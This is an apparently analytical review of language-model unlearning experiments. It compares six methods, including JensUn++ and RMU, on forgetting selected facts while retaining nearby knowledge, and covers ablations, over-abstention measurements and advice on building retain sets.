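Two of the six methods, JensUn and its successor JensUn++, train the model to refuse. The other four are RMU, NPO, GradDiff (gradient ascent with a GD retain loss) and PDU, which treats forgetting and retention as a constrained optimisation problem. The first column below gives the share of the 25 facts that the model still revealed in reply to at least one question. The other columns give the percentage of retained questions it answered correctly.

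| Method | Facts revealed | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Same form | Same word | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 44 | 36 | 48 | 36 | 70 | 86 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 0 | 14 | 19 | 6 | 42 | 64 |
| NPO | 96 | 16 | 21 | 38 | 26 | 58 | 85 |
| PDU | 92 | 12 | 24 | 34 | 20 | 64 | 87 |
| RMU | 100 | 0 | 38 | 45 | 34 | 56 | 84 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 36 | 43 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
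| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 32 | 43 | 36 | 70 | 87 |

On tier 0, every method lost at least 28 points. Four of the six methods, including both refusal methods, fell to zero, and the best of the six answered only 4 of the 25 questions. The methods use very different loss functions, so their shared failure suggests that the training data is the cause, since nothing in the coarse set shows the model that it should keep some facts about the shuttle.

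On same-form questions, scores ranged from 6 for GradDiff to 36 for JensUn++, which matched the original model. JensUn scored 24 with the same refusal-based approach and the same questions. The loss, or some other part of the method, therefore does affect scores on same-form questions.

JensUn++ also lost nothing on same-word questions. The researchers read its replies to ten questions that used the word "Challenger" in other senses, such as the Dodge muscle car, and found no refusals or gibberish. But when they asked for the year of the shuttle's first flight, the model said it was unable to verify the information. It seems to have refused because the question was about the shuttle, since neither the word "Challenger" nor the form of the question was enough alone to trigger a refusal. That differs from Chang and Lee's finding that similarly worded questions suffer most, though their IDK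 runs damaged every group of questions almost equally.

Models trained with other methods did react to the word "Challenger". The JensUn model included "No", the first word of its refusal target "No idea", in 6 of its 10 replies. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten questions but gave plausible answers when the researchers wrote "challenger" without a capital letter, so its forgetting apparently depended on the capitalized spelling.

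The coarse dataset's own test would have missed most of this damage, because its questions are reworded versions of the retained training questions. NPO raised accuracy on tiers 1 to 5 from 27.7% to 76.5% on that test, but lowered it from 36% to 21% on new questions about the same subjects. The retain loss had taught the model particular answers without protecting its knowledge of the subjects. GradDiff and PDU showed the same pattern. JensUn, JensUn++ and RMU, whose retain losses preserve the original model's behaviour instead of teaching stored answers, lost much less accuracy on the new questions.

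### After graded training

The researchers then trained with the same six methods on SUITE. The next table gives the average accuracy over all retained test questions, which was 51.1% before unlearning.

| Method | Retained: coarse | Retained: graded | Facts revealed: coarse | Facts revealed: graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 23.8 | 45.2 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 | 92 | 36 |
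| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 | 4 | 0 |

Five of the six averages rose. NPO's fell by a point, but this was still an improvement because NPO forgot far more than its coarse version, which had barely forgotten anything once the questions took an unfamiliar form. RMU kept more but still revealed every fact in at least one wording.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* concludes that training data matters at least as much as the choice of method. With the coarse questions, replacing GradDiff with JensUn++ raised the average by 23 points. Keeping GradDiff but switching to the graded questions raised it by 21. For the two refusal methods, switching to the graded questions added 3.4 points, and moving from JensUn to JensUn++ added 1.4.

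However, the researchers tuned each method separately on each dataset, so the training settings changed along with the questions. GradDiff's learning rate was ten times lower in the graded run, and its retain loss had twice the relative weight. Both changes should protect retained answers. In the graded run closest to the coarse settings, with equal loss weights and a learning rate five times lower than the coarse run's, GradDiff scored 39.7. The data probably explains much of GradDiff's gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

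The gains for the refusal methods shrink to about one point each when the settings are closer. JensUn scored 45.7 on the coarse data at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and 46.3 on the graded data at 4 × 10⁻⁶ with the same loss weights. JensUn++ scored 47.1 on the coarse data at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 48.2 on the graded data at 4 × 10⁻⁶. Small changes in the learning rate matter as much. JensUn's graded score rose from 46.3 to 48.8 when the rate went from 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁶, with complete forgetting in both runs. Differences of one or two points between single runs therefore mean little.

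The change on tier 0 is harder to dismiss. JensUn++ answered none of the 25 tier 0 questions after coarse training and 9 after graded training, compared with 11 for the original model. Those nine answers make up about two-fifths of its net gain, although tier 0 is only 4% of the test. Its scores on same-form and same-word questions fell slightly, from 36 to 32 and from 70 to 62, even though the graded set contained such questions and the coarse set did not. When the loss already protects distant questions, the graded data seems to help mainly on tier 0, where the coarse data left a gap.

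SUITE also changes several things at once. It adds reverse questions to the forget set, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and raises the number of distinct retain questions from 125 to 450. A run with 450 retain questions chosen without regard to closeness would show whether grading them by closeness helps or whether any larger and more varied set would work as well.

### How JensUn++ works

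JensUn++ keeps JensUn's Jensen-Shannon losses, which at first push the model only weakly towards the refusal, but it makes several changes relevant to how refusals spread.

To get the target refusal, the researchers asked each original model questions it could not answer, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular morning in 1863, and used its typical reply. For Llama, this was "I am unable to verify this information." They added "Unfortunately," at the front because that made the forgetting more complete and harder to reverse.

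Both losses also give the first token half of the weight and split the other half equally among the rest, because a model that starts with the wrong token never reaches the rest of its answer. In a 30-token answer, the first token gets 15 times the weight it would get under plain averaging. This weighting also keeps the first token of a short refusal from counting more than the first token of a long answer.

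A third change keeps the forget loss from dominating. At each step, the training program measures the size of the gradient of each loss with respect to the model's output scores, written g(forget) and g(retain), and rescales the forget loss:

α = ‖g(retain)‖ / ‖g(forget)‖

L = λ(forget) · α · L(forget) + λ(retain) · L(retain)

In the Llama runs on the Challenger topic, λ(forget) was 0.33 and λ(retain) was 1, so the push towards refusal stayed about a third as strong as the push to preserve answers. The rescaling applies only once both losses exceed a tiny threshold, because the retain loss starts at zero.

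JensUn++ also trains the model to break off an answer it has already begun. In half of the forget examples, the refusal directly follows the question. In the other half, part of the original answer, usually only a token or two, comes between the question and the refusal. The loss also pushes the model towards the first token of the refusal at every position within that partial answer.

The last change reorders the data so that each retain question is paired with a forget question in the same format, such as fill-in-the-blank. Each same-form question is paired with the forget question that served as its template, so the question about Usain Bolt sits next to the one about the seconds between lift-off and break-up. Because only the subject differs, the model can't tell from the form whether to refuse. The researchers used this pairing for all the methods in their graded runs.

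The program places up to two solved questions before each training question to encourage short answers. For JensUn++ alone, the solved questions placed before a retained question can include forget questions followed by refusals. The model therefore practises answering a retained question right after seeing a refusal, which could plausibly limit the spread.

### Which parts matter

The researchers removed one part at a time on the Challenger topic. On tier 0, a difference of 4 points is a single question.

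| Version of JensUn++ | Facts revealed | Retained, average | Tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 50.5 | 36 |
| No pairing | 0 | 48.0 | 36 |
| No loss balancing | 0 | 49.8 | 40 |
| No refusals after partial answers | 48 | 50.6 | 36 |
| No push towards refusal within partial answers | 0 | 48.8 | 32 |
| No "Unfortunately," | 8 | 49.2 | 32 |
| No same-form questions | 0 | 48.5 | 36 |
| No same-word questions | 0 | 49.5 | 40 |
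| No general knowledge | 0 | 50.0 | 32 |

Every version averaged at least 48.0 on retention, and the versions differ by about as much as neighbouring learning rates do, so no single part accounts for the good retention. The clearest effect was on forgetting. Refusals after partial answers reduced the share of revealed facts from 48% to zero. The version without loss balancing needed a learning rate more than ten times higher to forget at all, so its good retention score doesn't mean that balancing is useless.

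These tests don't cover the extra weight on the first token or the refusals placed before retained questions, though both seem relevant to over-abstention. They also don't include a run with tier 0 removed from the graded data, which would be the most direct way to confirm that tier 0 protects facts about the shuttle.

Leaving out the same-form questions did the most harm of the three changes to the data. Most of the drop in accuracy was on tiers 1 to 10, which fell from 34.4% to 30.8%, while accuracy on same-form questions fell only from 32% to 30%. Removing the same-word questions raised the score on same-word test questions from 62 to 68. The researchers suggest that other tiers already contain words such as "Challenger", so the same-word questions add little.

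Pairing is more interesting because its effect differs between refusal and suppression methods:

| Method | Retained: unpaired | Retained: paired | Facts revealed: unpaired | Facts revealed: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 46.2 | 45.2 | 40 | 4 |
| NPO | 42.9 | 39.8 | 28 | 12 |
| PDU | 48.0 | 46.8 | 72 | 36 |
| JensUn | 46.9 | 49.1 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 48.0 | 50.5 | 0 | 0 |

Pairing improved forgetting with the suppression methods but slightly lowered their retained accuracy. It raised retained accuracy only for the two methods with a refusal target. This fits the idea that contrasting pairs teach a model when to refuse, as the boundary examples in RULE are meant to do, but the evidence is gains of two or three points in single runs.

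### Four topics

The researchers also trained models to unlearn all four topics, either one after another or together. In the sequential runs on Llama, the model trained with JensUn++ revealed 3% of the facts, and its average retain accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.6%. The model trained with PDU had slightly higher retain accuracy, at 51.8%, but revealed 33% of the facts.

On tier 0, JensUn++ scored 38.7% in these runs, compared with 44.0% originally and 25.3% for JensUn. The Salem topic has no tier 0, so these figures cover 75 questions about the other three topics. Correct answers fell from 11 to 8 for the shuttle and from 9 to 8 for Spears, and stayed at 13 for Jobs.

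Other runs make the advantage of JensUn++ on tier 0 look less secure.

| Model | Original | JensUn, sequential | JensUn++, sequential | JensUn, together | JensUn++, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 25.3 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 38.7 | 24.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.0 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

JensUn++ was ahead in two of the six comparisons, level in one and slightly behind in three. On average, it lost 8 points on tier 0 and JensUn lost 10. The worst result for JensUn++ was on Ministral, where it lost 16 points after unlearning the topics together. Graded questions and a carefully designed loss reduced the damage to the nearest facts but didn't reliably prevent it.

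JensUn++ has a much clearer advantage in the replies to forget questions. After the sequential runs on Llama, a language model judged these shares of the replies to be gibberish:

| Method | Gibberish replies to forget questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% |
| GradDiff | 84.1% |
| PDU | 79.6% |
| JensUn | 77.2% |
| NPO | 25.3% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% |

Human readers disagreed with the judge in only 4 of 278 cases. The high rate for JensUn shows that training a model to refuse doesn't guarantee readable refusals. Many of its replies repeat "No" endlessly, probably because it trains on a repeated "No idea", whereas JensUn++ trains on one complete sentence.

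### Are the lost answers refusals?

SUITE's scores alone can't show whether the loss or the training questions do more to contain the spread. The judge marks an answer to a retained question as wrong if the model refuses, makes a mistake or writes gibberish, and it marks a refusal as wrong even when the correct answer follows. The paper doesn't report a refusal rate for retained questions.

The printed replies suggest that the methods fail in different ways. After coarse training, JensUn answered the question about the shuttle's first flight with repeated "No"s, NPO gave a wrong year and JensUn++ refused to answer. The original model had answered it correctly, so the refusal is a clear case of over-abstention. After graded training on all four topics, JensUn++ also refused to say which college friend went to India with Steve Jobs, and JensUn gave the wrong name, "Krishna". The original model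 had answered this question correctly too.

Some of the refusals replace answers that were already wrong, so they do not lower the accuracy score. For example, JensUn++ declined to name the material on the shuttle's nose cap, a question the original model had got wrong. On tier 0, the original model failed 14 of the 25 questions about the shuttle, and JensUn++ failed 16 of the 25 after graded training on the Challenger topic alone. The accuracy score would be the same whether none or all of those 16 failures were refusals.

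The evidence that JensUn++ over-abstains after coarse training is fairly strong. The model answered none of the 11 tier 0 questions that the original had answered correctly, its printed reply is the exact refusal from training, and it didn't tend to write gibberish. Most of those 11 losses are therefore probably needless refusals. We can't infer the same for GradDiff, whose 21-point gain is the best evidence that data matters, because it has no refusal target and its printed failures are mostly broken text.

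SUITE also leaves out the two standard refusal methods, IDK fine-tuning and DPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* tested DPO on Less Prominent Facts. The DPO model's accuracy on held-out events was 54.3%, between 56.0% for JensUn and 51.3% for the KL baseline, but it still revealed 32% of the facts it should have forgotten, compared with at most 1% for the other two. On identical data, the choice of refusal loss changed retained accuracy by up to 4.7 points, more than the graded data added for JensUn or JensUn++. But the held-out events are neighbouring subjects, so this comparison doesn't show how the losses affect facts as close as tier 0.

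A proper test would train IDK+GD, IDK+AP and JensUn++ on both the coarse and the graded questions, stop each run at the same level of forgetting, and count refusals only on questions that the original model answered correctly. If graded questions stopped IDK+GD from refusing facts about the shuttle, the case that the training questions matter more would be much stronger. If IDK+GD still refused them but IDK+AP did not, the result would favor the loss.

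### Tailored neighbours and general text

*From Anchors to Supervision* makes a second comparison of training data, between tailored neighbour questions and general Wikipedia text. The tailored questions came from the model itself. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-chat a person's name, asked it ten times for facts, and kept the people, works and dates that came up repeatedly. Starting from these, they found related subjects and had the model write questions with those subjects as answers. For Taylor Swift, one question was which British singer released a particular hidden track, and the answer was Ed Sheeran.

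The tailored questions did not prevent most of the damage. With GD as the retain loss, the neighbour score fell from 69.0 before unlearning to 58.4 with tailored questions and 56.4 with Wikipedia text. Forgetting was almost equally good in both runs, so it doesn't explain the small difference.

This result looks much weaker than SUITE's, but the two experiments measured different things. The target here was everything the model knew about a person, so there was no equivalent of tier 0, and the test covered only knowledge of related subjects. The runs used gradient ascent as the forget loss, so they aren't evidence about refusals. The small gain does suggest that close neighbours don't automatically protect a model when the forget loss is destructive.

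### Choosing a training mixture

If an unlearning request covers only some facts about a subject, the first priority for the retain set should be questions about other facts on the same subject. If the request covers Britney Spears's conservatorship, for example, the set should include questions about her albums and performances. This is the best-supported lesson from SUITE, because none of the six losses made up for the lack of such questions. If the request covers everything about a person, no such facts are left to include, and the closest useful examples are questions about other people and things connected with that person.

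The next priority is to write retained questions in the same form as the forget questions and to place each one close to its matching forget question in training. Removing same-form questions did more harm than removing either of the other two groups tested, and pairing helped both refusal methods. The boundary-set ablation by Guang and colleagues, which counts a refusal as a failure, suggests the same, as does a less clear ablation in RULE.

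General questions probably need to make up only a small share of the retain set. They were 50 of the 450 retain questions for the Challenger topic, and leaving them out made the result half a point worse. They may matter more when the retain set has little variety, since Yuan and colleagues' Alpaca examples seemed to help. Questions that only share a word with the topic seem optional with a method like JensUn++, but a developer using RMU would have more reason to test whether the model still answers them.

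Letting the model write its own neighbour questions would reduce the effort involved, but someone should check the answers. *From Anchors to Supervision* found that factual errors in the forget set hardly affected the results of gradient ascent. It did not test errors in the retain set, where a GD loss would train the model to repeat them.

The developer should also keep some questions from every group, and a few entire subjects, out of training. NPO's rise to 76.5% on its own training questions shows how a test without such questions can mislead. The developer should score Tier 0 separately, because an average over hundreds of questions can hide its complete loss. Tier 0 should also have more than 25 questions, since with 25, one changed answer moves the score by 4 points. Before unlearning begins, the developer should record which of these questions the model answers correctly, to separate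 over-abstention from harmless refusals.
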